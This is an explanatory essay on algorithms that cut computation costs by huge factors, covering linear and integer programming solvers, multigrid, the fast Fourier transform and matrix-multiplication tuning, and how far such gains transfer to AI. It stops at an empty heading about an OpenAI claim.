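# Algorithmic breakthroughs that cut the cost of specific problems a millionfold, and how far such gains carry over to AI

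## What an algorithmic cost reduction is and how it is measured

An algorithm is an exact procedure for solving any problem of a certain kind, such as putting a list in order or finding the shortest route on a map. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, some of which need far less computation than others. An algorithmic cost reduction happens when someone replaces an algorithm with one that needs less computation to get the same result on the same machine. The more familiar way to make computation cheaper has been to build better chips, following Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

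In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council relied on data about a single kind of problem. They reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms they found into 113 families, each solving the same problem. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm. Another 14% had improved so much that previously infeasible problems became feasible. Enormous gains have therefore occurred for a minority of problems, and what those gains mean depends on how they were measured.

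### Counting operations

Computer scientists compare algorithms by counting the elementary steps each one takes, such as adding or comparing two numbers, and express the count in terms of n, the size of the input. In an example from Sherry and Thompson, putting n filenames into alphabetical order might take 0.5(n² + n) steps. Sorting 1,000 names would then take 500,500 steps, and sorting 2,000 would take 2,001,000, almost exactly four times as many.

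The growth rate, or asymptotic complexity, describes only this pattern, in which doubling the input quadruples the work. Computer scientists write it as O(n²), leaving out the smaller term and the one half in front. That fixed multiplier of one half is called the constant factor.

The algorithm with the slower growth is always faster on a large enough input, and the constant factor determines how large that is. A method that takes 100n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps when the input size n is below 100, and faster when n is above 100. A method that becomes faster only at sizes beyond any that people meet in practice is nicknamed a galactic algorithm. Sherry and Thompson cite the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and its successors. The constant factors in these methods are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working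 implementation of any of them.

If that were the usual pattern, most published improvements would be worth little. Sherry and Thompson tested this by counting steps from the original papers with the constants included. They could do this for the first and last algorithm in 65% of the algorithm families they studied, and the gains were nearly the same as when constants were ignored. They acknowledge that the algorithms whose steps they could not count may have the worst constants, so the result holds for ordinary algorithms but is less certain for the most intricate ones.

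### A gain has no size apart from n

Sherry and Thompson define the improvement from an old algorithm to a new one as a ratio:

gain at size n = (operations of the old algorithm at size n) ÷ (operations of the new algorithm at size n)

One way to find a name in an alphabetical list is to start at the top and read down, which in the worst case means checking all n names. A faster way is to check the middle name, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat with the other half. Each check halves the number of names left, so the number of checks is about the base-2 logarithm of n. For a thousand names, the first method needs up to 1,000 checks and the second about 10, a 100-fold gain. For a million names, the first needs up to 1,000,000 and the second about 20, a 50,000-fold gain.

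Those two figures compare the same two methods and differ only because the list is longer. The saving also depends on the list already being in order. The halving method fails on a shuffled list, and sorting the names for a single search would take more work than reading down from the top.

Problem size matters just as much for algorithms that people use. For nearest-neighbour search, finding the stored item closest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson put the improvement at 15-fold for an input of 100 and about 4 million-fold for an input of 100 million. Of all the algorithm families they studied, 18% improved faster than hardware at a problem size of a thousand, 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. A writer can therefore strengthen the case that algorithms have improved faster than hardware, or that they have not, by choosing the problem size.

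A large n can also produce a gain over a computation that nobody would have run. The maximum subarray problem, which has uses in genetics, asks which stretch of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first solution, in 1977, took on the order of n³ steps. By 1982, after two intermediate improvements, Joseph Kadane had one that took on the order of n. At n = 1 million the ratio is a trillion, but nobody saved that much computation in practice, because the old method would have needed 10¹⁸ steps, or more than thirty years at a billion steps a second. In the extreme case where the old and new methods both take exponentially many steps, Sherry and Thompson count the effective gain as zero, on the grounds that the problem was too large to solve before and still is.

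### Hardware, algorithm and implementation

Users notice running time, and running time depends on more than the number of operations. It equals the number of operations divided by the number that the machine completes each second. That rate in turn equals the machine's peak speed multiplied by the share of the peak that the program manages to use. A total speed-up therefore splits into three factors:

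total speed-up = (old operations ÷ new operations) × (new peak speed ÷ old peak speed) × (new share of peak ÷ old share of peak)

The first factor is the algorithmic gain, the second is hardware, and the third is implementation, meaning how well the code fits the machine. These factors multiply, so the combined speed-up can be far larger than any one of them. Cook, on his mathematics blog, cites Bob Bixby's estimate that between 1987 and 2002 machines and algorithms each made software for solving linear programs (planning problems with many constraints) about a thousand times faster, or about a million times faster together. The often-repeated figure of a 43-million-fold speed-up in the same field is also a product of such factors.

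Implementation is the factor people most often forget, and improving it can make a program much faster without a new algorithm. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) give the standard demonstration in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, where they asked how computing would get faster once transistors stopped shrinking. They took a four-line program that multiplies two matrices, written in Python, a language designed to be easy to write, and tuned it step by step. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, reports that the program ran 47 times faster than the original when rewritten in C, and 62,806 times faster once fully optimised.

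*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), an MIT lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, breaks a similar run into its steps for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The last column below comes from dividing each running time by the next.

| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | – |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 |
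| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5 |
| Compiler's optimisation settings switched on | 54.63 | 3.3 |
| Loops spread over many processor cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| Work divided into small blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Compiler set to handle several numbers per instruction | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Those instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The job went from almost six hours to under half a second, a total speedup that Schardl gives as a factor of 53,292. Every version does the same arithmetic. Each of the roughly 16.8 million entries in the answer takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, or about 137 billion operations in all, and multiplying the speed Schardl lists for any row by its running time gives that same total. The algorithmic gain, as the formula defines it, is therefore 1, meaning no gain. The speedup came from using more of the same machine's peak speed,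 about 42% instead of less than a thousandth of one percent. Dividing the work into blocks, which keeps numbers close to the processor while they are in use, could arguably count as a new algorithm, but it contributed only a factor of 2.3.

MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, the laboratory's own account of the paper, attributes this slack to decades in which faster chips let programmers put convenience first. They reused general code for particular jobs and stacked layers of software on top of each other. If each layer is 80% as efficient as purpose-built code, twenty layers leave a program about 100 times slower than it could be. An optimiser can recover that loss only once, because the program is then near the machine's limit and further savings have to come from fewer operations or a better machine.

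Implementation can also hide a real algorithmic gain. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* compares a plain Python version of Strassen's method with the routine in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. For matrices with N rows, the operation count of Strassen's method grows as N^2.81 instead of the usual N³, but NumPy's routine was still faster by orders of magnitude because it was better implemented.

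### Four checks on a headline factor

When a new method is said to need thousands or millions of times less computation than an old one, both should solve the same problem, at the same size and to the same accuracy, and the old method should be the best one available.

People can easily miss that a new program solves a different problem when it does everything its buyer wants. MIT CSAIL mentions a programmer who needs software to recognise a spoken "yes" or "no" and adapts a program that recognises a wide range of words. A recogniser built for only those two words could need far less computation. That saving may be well worth having, but it comes from narrowing the task and doesn't reduce the computation needed to recognise speech in general.

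A faster algorithm can also be less accurate. Sherry and Thompson count only exact algorithms, which guarantee the best answer. For one kind of search tree, the best exact method they list dates from 1971 and takes on the order of n log n steps. They leave out a 1989 method that takes on the order of n steps, because it is approximate. At n = 1 million, those figures would suggest a speedup of about 20 times if the constants are similar. The 1989 method is the better choice for an engineer who can accept an approximate tree, but part of its speedup comes from giving a weaker answer.

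The choice of baseline distorts a measured cost reduction the most. In the matrix example, the baseline was plain Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a rerun of the experiment by developers of a faster version of Python, calls matrix multiplication "a problem that Python is completely unsuited for" and warns of exaggerated results. Anyone doing serious work would have started with a library like NumPy, which was about 2,990 times as fast as plain Python on smaller matrices, with 1,500 rows and columns.

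Schardl included such a baseline, Intel's tuned library, MKL. In the first set of runs it took 0.41 seconds against 0.39 for the hand-optimised program, so the 53,292-fold speed-up shrinks to about 5% when measured against a product that already existed. When Schardl measured again with many matrix multiplications per run instead of one, the first call turned out to be slower than the rest, and MKL's time fell to about 0.30 seconds, which beat the hand-optimised program. On a newer machine, MKL took about 0.11 seconds with one setting for sharing work among cores and about 0.06 with another, while the hand-optimised program took 0.12. Even an expert trying to make a fair comparison can underestimate the baseline by not adjusting a setting.

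### The same ideas applied to AI

Most current AI systems are models, which are very large collections of numbers. A developer adjusts these numbers through repeated calculation on examples until the model gives useful outputs. This calculation is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Training cost is the computation or money a developer spends once to produce a model. It does not depend on how many people later use the model.

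Inference cost is the computation or money spent each time someone uses the finished model. For a popular model, it can add up to more than the training cost. A change that lowers one of these costs may leave the other unchanged or even raise it.

Compute-equivalent gain adapts the gain formula to training. It is how many times as much training computation the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a test score that the new one reaches with 10²³, the gain is 10. "The same result" here means the same score on a chosen test, so the gain can change with the test. It can also change with the amount of computation, just as the gain from the halving method changes with the length of the list. A gain that changes in this way is called scale-dependent.

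Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a capability that already exists. If one developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of skill and another reaches it two years later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress over those years is tenfold. This need not match how much further the leading developer gets with the same amount of computation.

These measures allow AI to be compared with the older cases, but they do not show whether the older savings carry over. A better method for an operation saves a general AI system computation only if the system uses that operation. Even then, the saving cannot exceed the operation's share of the system's total computation, a limit known as Amdahl's law. For each large reduction on record, the question is therefore how much, if at all, it reduces the computation a general AI system needs.

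## Linear and integer programming: the 43-million-fold claim taken apart

The often-repeated factor of 43 million comes from linear programming, a way of working out the best plan when there is only so much time, material or money. Suppose a workshop earns $50 on each table and $40 on each chair. A table takes three hours of carpentry and one hour of painting, and a chair takes two hours of each. The workshop has 12 hours of carpentry and 6 hours of painting a day. With x tables and y chairs, the problem is:

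maximise 50x + 40y, where 3x + 2y ≤ 12 (carpentry), x + 2y ≤ 6 (painting), and neither x nor y is negative

This is a linear program. The quantities to choose, x and y, are its variables, and the limits are its constraints. "Linear" means that variables are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, so the tenth chair takes as long and earns as much as the first. On a graph, the plans that meet every constraint fill a four-sided area, and one of its corners always gives the highest profit. The corners here are making nothing ($0), three chairs ($120), four tables ($200), and three tables with one and a half chairs ($210, the highest). An industrial model may have millions of variables and far too many corners to check.

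If the workshop can't sell half a chair, x and y must be whole numbers and the problem becomes an integer program. (It is a mixed-integer program if only some of the variables must be whole.) Rounding the earlier answer doesn't work. Three tables and two chairs need 13 hours of carpentry, and three tables and one chair earn only $190, while the best whole-number plan, four tables and no chairs, earns $200. With many variables, a computer may have to search an enormous number of combinations to find the best plan and prove that no other beats it.

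### One model, 29.8 days and 59 seconds

*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cites an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A production planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear programming algorithms of the time. In 2003 it took about one minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

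The algorithmic part is therefore well short of a million, and it comes from a single model. The figure probably originated in a test described in Bixby's (2015) lecture slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Robert Bixby co-founded the company behind CPLEX, a commercial program for solving linear and integer programs, first released in 1988. In November 2002 he started that first version on a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. It took 29.8 days. On the same computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the first.

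A thousand times 29.8 days is almost exactly 82 years, so the 82-year figure was almost certainly calculated by multiplying the measured time by an estimate of how much slower computers were in 1988. This assumes that a 1988 computer could have held such a large model in memory.

Running every version on the same computer removes the effect of hardware, but the remaining speedup could come from fewer operations, better-written code, or both. Bixby's slide lists the algorithm as the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. If all three versions used it, the whole factor of 43,500 came from carrying out that method better.

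### What changed in linear programming

The simplex method starts at one corner, moves to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit, and repeats this until no neighbour has a higher profit. For the workshop, it could go from making nothing to four tables, then to three tables and one and a half chairs, where it would stop. In many industrial models, a large number of constraints meet at the same corner. The method can then take many steps without increasing the profit, a difficulty known as degeneracy.

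Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint. In the workshop's dual, the variables are the prices of an hour of carpentry and an hour of painting. The optimal prices are $15 and $5, which value the available hours at $210, the same as the best profit. The dual simplex method uses the dual, which may be much less degenerate than the original problem.

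Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, shows how much that can matter, using a model with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables that assigned an airline's aircraft to flights. In 1987, CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a plan that met all the constraints. A later version, on a single workstation, took 27,765 seconds with the primal simplex method and 2,440 with the dual. A better rule for choosing each move, known as steepest edge, cut the dual method's time to 273 seconds. The rule compares possible moves by their gain per unit of distance, which takes more computation per step, but the solver needs fewer steps.

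Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the middle of the area of possible plans instead of along its edges. Interest in them grew rapidly after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. They need few steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations. Bixby lists a run from 1989 on an airline crew-scheduling problem in which five interior-point calculations, with up to 45,083 variables, took between 9 and 33 steps each.

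No single method is fastest on every model. On the aircraft model, the barrier method took 1,400 seconds, far less than the primal simplex method but about five times as long as the dual simplex method with steepest edge. In a more recent test on a crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and 1.3 million variables, the barrier method took 25.9 seconds, the primal 93.1 and the dual 416. Sifting, a technique designed for models with few constraints and very many variables, took 11.9 seconds. It solves the problem with a small selection of the variables and adds others only when they would improve the solution.

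Most constraints involve only a few variables, and sparse linear algebra exploits this. If the aircraft model is written as a table with a row for each constraint and a column for each variable, only about one entry in 290 is nonzero. A solver that stores and processes only those entries avoids nearly all the arithmetic. It also has to choose a good order for its calculations, because a poor one turns many of the zeros into nonzero entries.

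In the 1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker Silicon Graphics built a barrier solver that used better ordering and ran about 40 times faster than OSL, a rival product from IBM. Bixby attributes a factor of 3 to 4 to the ordering algorithm, 3 to 4 to newer hardware and 4 to 5 to running on eight processors, so most of the speedup came from the machine.

Before any of these methods starts, presolve simplifies the model by removing constraints that cannot affect the solution and variables whose values are already determined. The gain depends on how redundant the model is.

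### Branching and cutting in integer programs

Integer programs need a further method, branch and bound. For the workshop, a solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets $210, with one and a half chairs. No whole-number plan can earn more, so $210 is an upper bound. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with at most one chair and one with at least two. The best answers in these branches are $206.67 and $180. The first still includes a third of a table, so the solver splits that branch again, into at most three tables ($190) and at least four ($200). All the remaining answers are whole, so the solver picks the highest, $200, after solving five linear programs. On a large model, it can discard a branch as soon as the branch's bound is no better than a plan it has already found.

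A cutting plane can avoid the branching. Adding the workshop's two constraints gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum can't exceed 4. The new constraint x + y ≤ 4 rules out three tables with one and a half chairs, but it doesn't rule out any whole-number plan. Solving the linear program again with this constraint gives four tables and $200, so this method solves two linear programs instead of five.

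The saving can be far larger on a real model. Bixby's 2015 slides include a supply-chain problem on which the 1997 version of CPLEX went through 489,870 branches and almost 7.9 million simplex steps. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and reached the same answer with 12 branches and 2,906 steps, about a 2,700-fold reduction in steps. The modellers had to fix part of the schedule by hand before the 1997 version could get even that far. Ten years later the solver could handle their original model in about 100 seconds, and the plan was 20% better.

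Some models can be solved only with presolve. One customer's model had just 51 variables, yet after 1.4 days and 32 million branches the solver had improved neither its best solution nor its bound. Bixby reduced the problem to a tiny example, which amounts to maximizing x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are whole numbers, positive or negative. Branching never ends, because whatever limit is placed on one variable, the other can take a fractional value that keeps the sum at one half. Presolve divides the constraint by two and rounds the right side down to get x + y ≤ 0, so the maximum is 0.

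Commercial solvers took decades to adopt much of this theory. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that almost none of about thirty years of published work on integer programming had reached commercial products by the late 1990s. In 1998 CPLEX's developers set out to include as much of this backlog as they could, a source of improvement that can be used up only once. The resulting version was more than ten times faster than the one before, the largest jump in the program's history.

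### How the averages compare

Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, reviewed the progress of linear programming software since 1987. His review is the source of the estimate that algorithms and machines each made solving a thousand times faster. He later extended the results to 2004. He ran the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods on each model in his test set and compared the fastest time with that of the 1988 primal simplex method. On average, algorithms became about 3,300 times faster, while machines became about 1,600 times faster. Together, these gains reduced a two-month calculation to about a second. The average algorithmic gain was about a thirteenth of the algorithmic gain on Grötschel's model.

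The council also gave an algorithmic factor of about 30,000 for mixed-integer programs between 1991 and 2008. This appears to come from a test that Bixby ran in late 2007. He ran 1,892 real-world models with each of twelve versions of CPLEX on identical computers, stopping any run that reached 30,000 seconds. For each pair of consecutive versions, he left out the models that neither could solve and averaged the speed-ups on the rest using the geometric mean, which suits ratios because it multiplies them instead of adding. He then multiplied the averages and got a factor of over 29,000, which he called a projection.

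Andrea Lodi directly compared the first and last of the same CPLEX versions on 1,734 models and found an average speed-up of 67.9, far below Bixby's 29,000, according to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022). If Bixby's chain had used the same models and time limit for every pair of versions, the times of the middle versions would have cancelled out, leaving only the direct ratio between first and last. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from leaving out different models at each step. The factor of 29,000 does not measure how much faster CPLEX became at solving any fixed set of models.

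The direct figure understates the progress, though, because a model that the 1991 version could not finish counts as taking 30,000 seconds, the time limit, when it might have taken years. On the same hardware, the 1991 version solved 15% of a set of 1,852 models within the limit, and the 2007 version solved 67%.

In his 2017 update of the slides, Bixby used the same chained method to calculate a gain of about 1.3 million-fold since 1991 from algorithms alone. He multiplied the CPLEX figure by the later gains of Gurobi, a solver from another company he co-founded. The early part of the combined figure has the weakness just described.

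### Two decades of solvers on one computer

Koch and colleagues studied a later period and used solvers from several companies. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver available around 2001 with the fastest available around 2020, running both on the same modern computer. They estimated the hardware gain separately by running old software on a Pentium III and on the modern computer.

| Test | Period | Gain from software | Gain from hardware |
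|---|---|---|---|
| One linear program (Bixby) | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | about 1,000 |
| Linear programs, average (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 |
| Linear programs, average (Koch and colleagues) | about 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 |
| Integer programs, average (Koch and colleagues) | about 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 |

For linear programs, a 3,300-fold gain over sixteen years is about 66% a year, while a ninefold gain over about two decades is about 12% a year. The test designs differ, but Bixby also found that the algorithms did not improve significantly between 2004 and about 2015, then gained about threefold on large models by 2022. The rapid progress of the 1990s did not continue. For integer programs, Koch and colleagues estimate that software kept improving by about 22% a year.

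Individual results varied widely around those averages. Koch and colleagues list one integer program that took more than 32 hours with old software on the old computer and 2.67 seconds with new software on the new one. Software and hardware together made it about 43,700 times faster, compared with an average of 1,000 for integer programs. The old solver examined 28,354 branches, while the new one needed only the first linear program. Another problem became only 57 times faster, because the new solver still had to search 192,719 branches. A new cutting plane or presolve rule helps a great deal when a model has the structure it exploits, and hardly at all otherwise. The hardware speedup also varied, from about 16 to 47 times across the linear programs in the study.

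The average 50-fold speed-up for integer programs also leaves out the problems on which the new solvers improved most. It can be calculated only from problems that the old solvers could finish, and they finished 105 of the 339 in this test within 24 hours. One standard collection of 240 problems included 149 that none of the old solvers could finish in a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers finished these in 104 seconds on average.

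Calculating a speed-up for those cases would mean inventing a time for the old solvers, and Koch and colleagues show how much the result depends on the time chosen. If they count an unsolved problem as taking the full time limit, the speed-up on the collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If they count it as taking 100 times the limit, a common kind of penalty in such tests, the 24-hour figure becomes 8,125. They therefore report the speed-up and the newly solvable problems separately.

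A computer twelve times faster would have let the old solvers finish few more of those problems within two hours, because only 14 of them had taken between 2 and 24 hours.

The choice of problems also favours the new solvers. Problems enter such collections because they are difficult for existing software, and developers have tuned recent solvers on them. Koch and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate progress, but tuning alone seems unlikely to explain why solution times for 149 problems fell from more than a day to a couple of minutes.

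### Solvers on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. GPUs work best on tables with few zeros, but a solver's tables are almost all zeros. The simplex method is also hard to divide among many processors, because each step depends on the one before.

PDLP, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2021, suits GPUs better. It avoids solving the large systems of equations and instead repeatedly multiplies the sparse table by a list of numbers, work that thousands of small processors can share. It usually gives a less exact answer than the simplex method. A comparison between PDLP on a GPU and a simplex solver on an ordinary processor can therefore reflect differences in algorithm, hardware and accuracy at once.

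### Where the gains travel

A faster solver helps with every task that someone has already written as a linear or integer program. CPLEX's developers supplied the solver as a component that other programs could call, so a business could upgrade it and keep its own model. Bixby lists the fields in which Gurobi found more than 200 new customers in 2012, including airlines, electricity, forestry, mining, sports scheduling and online dating. The tasks in these fields have little in common except that each is a choice among plans under limits that people can write as sums.

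Writing the model takes work too, apart from solving it. In the 1970s, according to Bixby, an application took three or four years to develop and needed people who were expert in computing, data, algorithms and modelling. This work became easier once companies kept their records in databases and solvers needed less expert attention.

Better solvers can also speed up some tasks in statistics and machine learning. Research related to Bixby's history includes work on two of these tasks, choosing the few variables that best predict an outcome and building decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions.

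Training a large neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, is hard to express as a linear or integer program. Training adjusts numbers that multiply one another through many layers, so the error to reduce is not a sum of variables times fixed numbers. Approximating it with linear constraints and whole-number choices would require so many extra variables that the translated problem would be far harder than the original training. An AI system can still call a solver to schedule a fleet, for example, and that calculation gets the full benefit of the better algorithms, but running the AI system itself takes as much computation as before.

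## Methods that change how cost grows: multigrid, the Fourier transform and many-body simulation

Linear programming solvers got faster through dozens of separate improvements, and finding out how much any one of them helps with a given model requires running it. Multigrid, the fast Fourier transform and the fast multipole method each reduce how quickly the amount of computation grows with problem size. Their gains can therefore be calculated from the problem size, and they can exceed a millionfold at sizes used in practice.

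### Poisson's equation and multigrid

Poisson's equation gives the steady temperature inside an object from its heat sources, or the electric potential around a set of charges. Physicists and engineers solve it constantly, often as one step of a larger simulation. They cover the object with a grid of points and calculate the value at each point. A cube with n points along each edge has n³ unknown values. Each value must equal the average of its six neighbours plus a fixed amount for any source at that point, so there are also n³ equations.

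The method taught in schools is elimination, which uses one equation to remove one unknown from the other equations and repeats this until only one unknown is left. If the points are listed row by row and layer by layer, a point's most distant neighbour in the list is the one in the next layer, n² places later. Removing one unknown then changes up to n² later equations with up to n² terms each, which takes about n⁴ operations. This version, called banded elimination after the band of nonzero numbers it works on, takes about n⁷ operations to remove all n³ unknowns, or about 4.4 trillion at n = 64.

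The number of operations in full multigrid grows as n³. Ignoring constant factors, the gain is therefore n⁴, which is 16,777,216 at n = 64 but only 65,536 at n = 16.

Multigrid builds on a simpler method that starts with a guess for every value and improves it in repeated sweeps. Each sweep moves every value towards the one its neighbours imply. This reduces some errors quickly and others hardly at all. For example, a temperature calculation might divide a rod into 64 intervals and, in each sweep, move every value two-thirds of the way to what its two neighbours imply. If the errors alternate between one degree too high and one degree too low, a sweep cuts them to a third. If the error is instead one smooth bump along the whole rod, each point's neighbours are wrong by almost the same amount as the point itself, so a sweep reduces the error by only about 0.08%. Cutting it to a tenth takes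 nearly 2,900 sweeps.

On a coarser grid, the same bump is no longer smooth. With the rod divided into 4 intervals, the error changes a good deal from one point to the next, and each sweep reduces it by about 20%. Eleven sweeps now do the work of 2,900, and each handles 3 points instead of 63. A multigrid cycle uses this as follows:

1. Do a few sweeps on the fine grid, which removes the jagged part of the error.
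2. Calculate how far each equation still is from being satisfied, and transfer these amounts to a grid with half as many points in each direction.
3. Find the correction on that grid by the same procedure, using a still coarser grid, and so on down to a grid so small that elimination costs almost nothing.
4. Interpolate the correction back to the fine grid, add it, and do a few more sweeps to remove any jaggedness that the interpolation introduced.

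In a cube, each coarser grid has an eighth as many points as the next finer one. The work on all the grids together is therefore 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7 times the work on the finest.

Full multigrid also finds its first guess with little computation. It solves the problem on the coarsest grid, then uses each solution as the starting guess for the next finer grid. The guess is so close that one or two cycles bring the remaining error below the error introduced by the grid itself. Elimination solves the grid's equations more exactly, but the extra digits don't make the answer to the original problem more accurate, because those equations only approximate it. With a fixed number of cycles per grid, the work per point stays the same however fine the grid becomes.

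Researchers took three decades to get from n⁷ to n³. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine analysed elimination for electronic computers in 1947. Successive over-relaxation moves each value a carefully chosen distance past the one its neighbours imply. David Young showed in his 1950 thesis that this cuts the number of sweeps per digit of accuracy from about n² to about n. The conjugate gradient method, from 1952, chooses each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones. In the 1970s researchers combined it with preconditioning, a quick approximate solution at each step, and reduced the number of steps per digit to about √n. Radii Fedorenko had described a multigrid method in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but few people used it until Achi Brandt showed in 1977 how efficient it could be.

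| Method | Date | Growth in operations | At n = 64, ignoring constants | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination | 1947 | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion | – |
| Successive over-relaxation | 1950 | n⁴ log n | 101 million | 43,700 |
| Preconditioned conjugate gradients | 1970s | n³·⁵ log n | 12.6 million | 8 |
| Full multigrid | 1977 | n³ | 262,144 | 48 |

Most of the 16.8 million-fold saving came from Young's 1950 method. Compared with that method, full multigrid saved a factor of 384.

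Constant factors also reduce the total. Banded elimination takes about n⁷ operations if it uses the symmetry of the equations, so its constant is about 1. By Brandt's standard, a well-designed multigrid solver should take less than ten times the work of evaluating every equation once. One evaluation takes roughly 8 operations per point, so a good solver might need 80 per point. On that estimate, the gain is about 210,000 at n = 64 and passes a million at about n = 95. Simulations often use finer grids than that, so they can reach a millionfold gain, although the usual example is slightly too small to show it. At n = 1,000, the formula gives a gain of a trillion before constants, and elimination would take more than 30,000 years at a billion operations a second.

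Multigrid depends on a few sweeps leaving an error smooth enough for a coarse grid to represent. High-frequency sound waves break this condition because a coarse grid has too few points to follow the wave. Materials whose properties jump sharply from place to place are also difficult. The plain method can be slow or fail on such problems, though researchers have developed special versions for many of them.

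### The fast Fourier transform

Multigrid separates smooth errors from jagged ones. A Fourier transform makes a much finer separation of this kind, splitting a signal such as a sound recording into waves of different frequencies. From n measurements x(0), x(1), …, x(n−1) it calculates n outputs, each giving the strength and position of one wave:

X(k) = x(0) + x(1)·wᵏ + x(2)·w²ᵏ + … + x(n−1)·w⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵏ

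Here w is a complex number that represents a turn through 1/n of a circle, so n such turns make a full circle and wⁿ = 1. Each of the n outputs is a sum of n terms, so calculating them all directly takes on the order of n² steps.

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) divides the measurements into those with even numbers and those with odd numbers. Let E be the transform of the even half and O the transform of the odd half. Then

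X(k) = E(k) + wᵏ·O(k)

X(k + n/2) = E(k) − wᵏ·O(k)

The minus sign appears because n/2 turns make half a circle, which multiplies by −1. Each pair of values E(k) and O(k) therefore gives two outputs with almost the same work as one. For the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 4, the even half (1 and 3) has the transform 4 and −2, and the odd half (2 and 4) has the transform 6 and −2. X(0) and X(2) are then 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 − 6 = −2, and the other two outputs follow in the same way from −2 and −2.

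A single split halves the work, since two transforms of half the length take 2 × (n/2)² = n²/2 steps. The large saving comes from splitting each half again and repeating until every piece holds one measurement. This takes log₂ n rounds, and recombining the pieces from each round takes on the order of n steps, so the total is on the order of n log n steps.

The gain is therefore about n/log₂ n, which is about 100 at n = 1,000 and about 3.8 million at n = 100 million. At a billion steps a second, the direct method would need almost four months for 100 million measurements, and the FFT under three seconds. Counting ordinary additions and multiplications makes the gains about 1.6 times larger, because the numbers are complex and the direct sum takes about 8n² of these operations, while the simplest FFT takes about 5n log₂ n. The FFT gives the same answer as the direct sum, usually with smaller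 rounding errors.

James Cooley of IBM and John Tukey of Princeton published the method in 1965, although Carl Friedrich Gauss had used a version of it around 1805. Hindustan Times' *This 60-year-old algorithm made modern tech possible* traces their work to a project for President Kennedy's science advisers on detecting underground nuclear tests from seismic records. It calls the method a hundred times faster than anything before it, which matches the formula for about a thousand measurements. The gain passed a millionfold only later, when people had long enough signals.

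Improvements since then have been tiny by comparison, together saving a quarter of the operations in the 1965 method. In 1968 R. Yavne reduced the constant from 5 to 4. *A modified split-radix FFT with reduced arithmetic complexity* (Johnson and Frigo, 2007) describes a method that needs about 6% fewer operations than Yavne's, matching a count that James Van Buskirk had reached shortly before. Alman and Rao reduced the constant to 3.75 in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*.

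If a signal contains only k of the n possible waves, some methods can find them in on the order of k log n steps. For a signal with a million measurements and a thousand waves, that would be about a thousand times fewer steps than the FFT takes, if the constant factors were equal. These methods do not help with a signal that contains all frequencies.

The FFT can be used for any calculation that can be rewritten as a Fourier transform, and surprisingly many can. Medical scanners, radar and mobile networks use it to process signals. Bright (2021), in *Fast Multiplication and the Discrete Fourier Transform*, uses it to multiply very long whole numbers. With the method taught in school, the work grows with the square of the numbers' length, but with the transform it grows only slightly faster than the length.

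The Fourier transform can also be used to solve Poisson's equation. In a box, each wave in the source produces a wave of the same shape in the solution, multiplied by a known factor. A solver can therefore transform the source, multiply each wave by its factor and transform back. Roger Hockney published a method based on this idea in 1965, twelve years before Brandt's paper. In a cube with n = 64, the two transforms take roughly 90 operations per point, about the same as the estimate of 80 for multigrid. Multigrid's 16.8-million-fold gain therefore disappears when it is compared with this method. But multigrid also works on irregular shapes and uneven materials, where the waves can no longer be solved for separately.

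### OpenAI's claim of a faster transform

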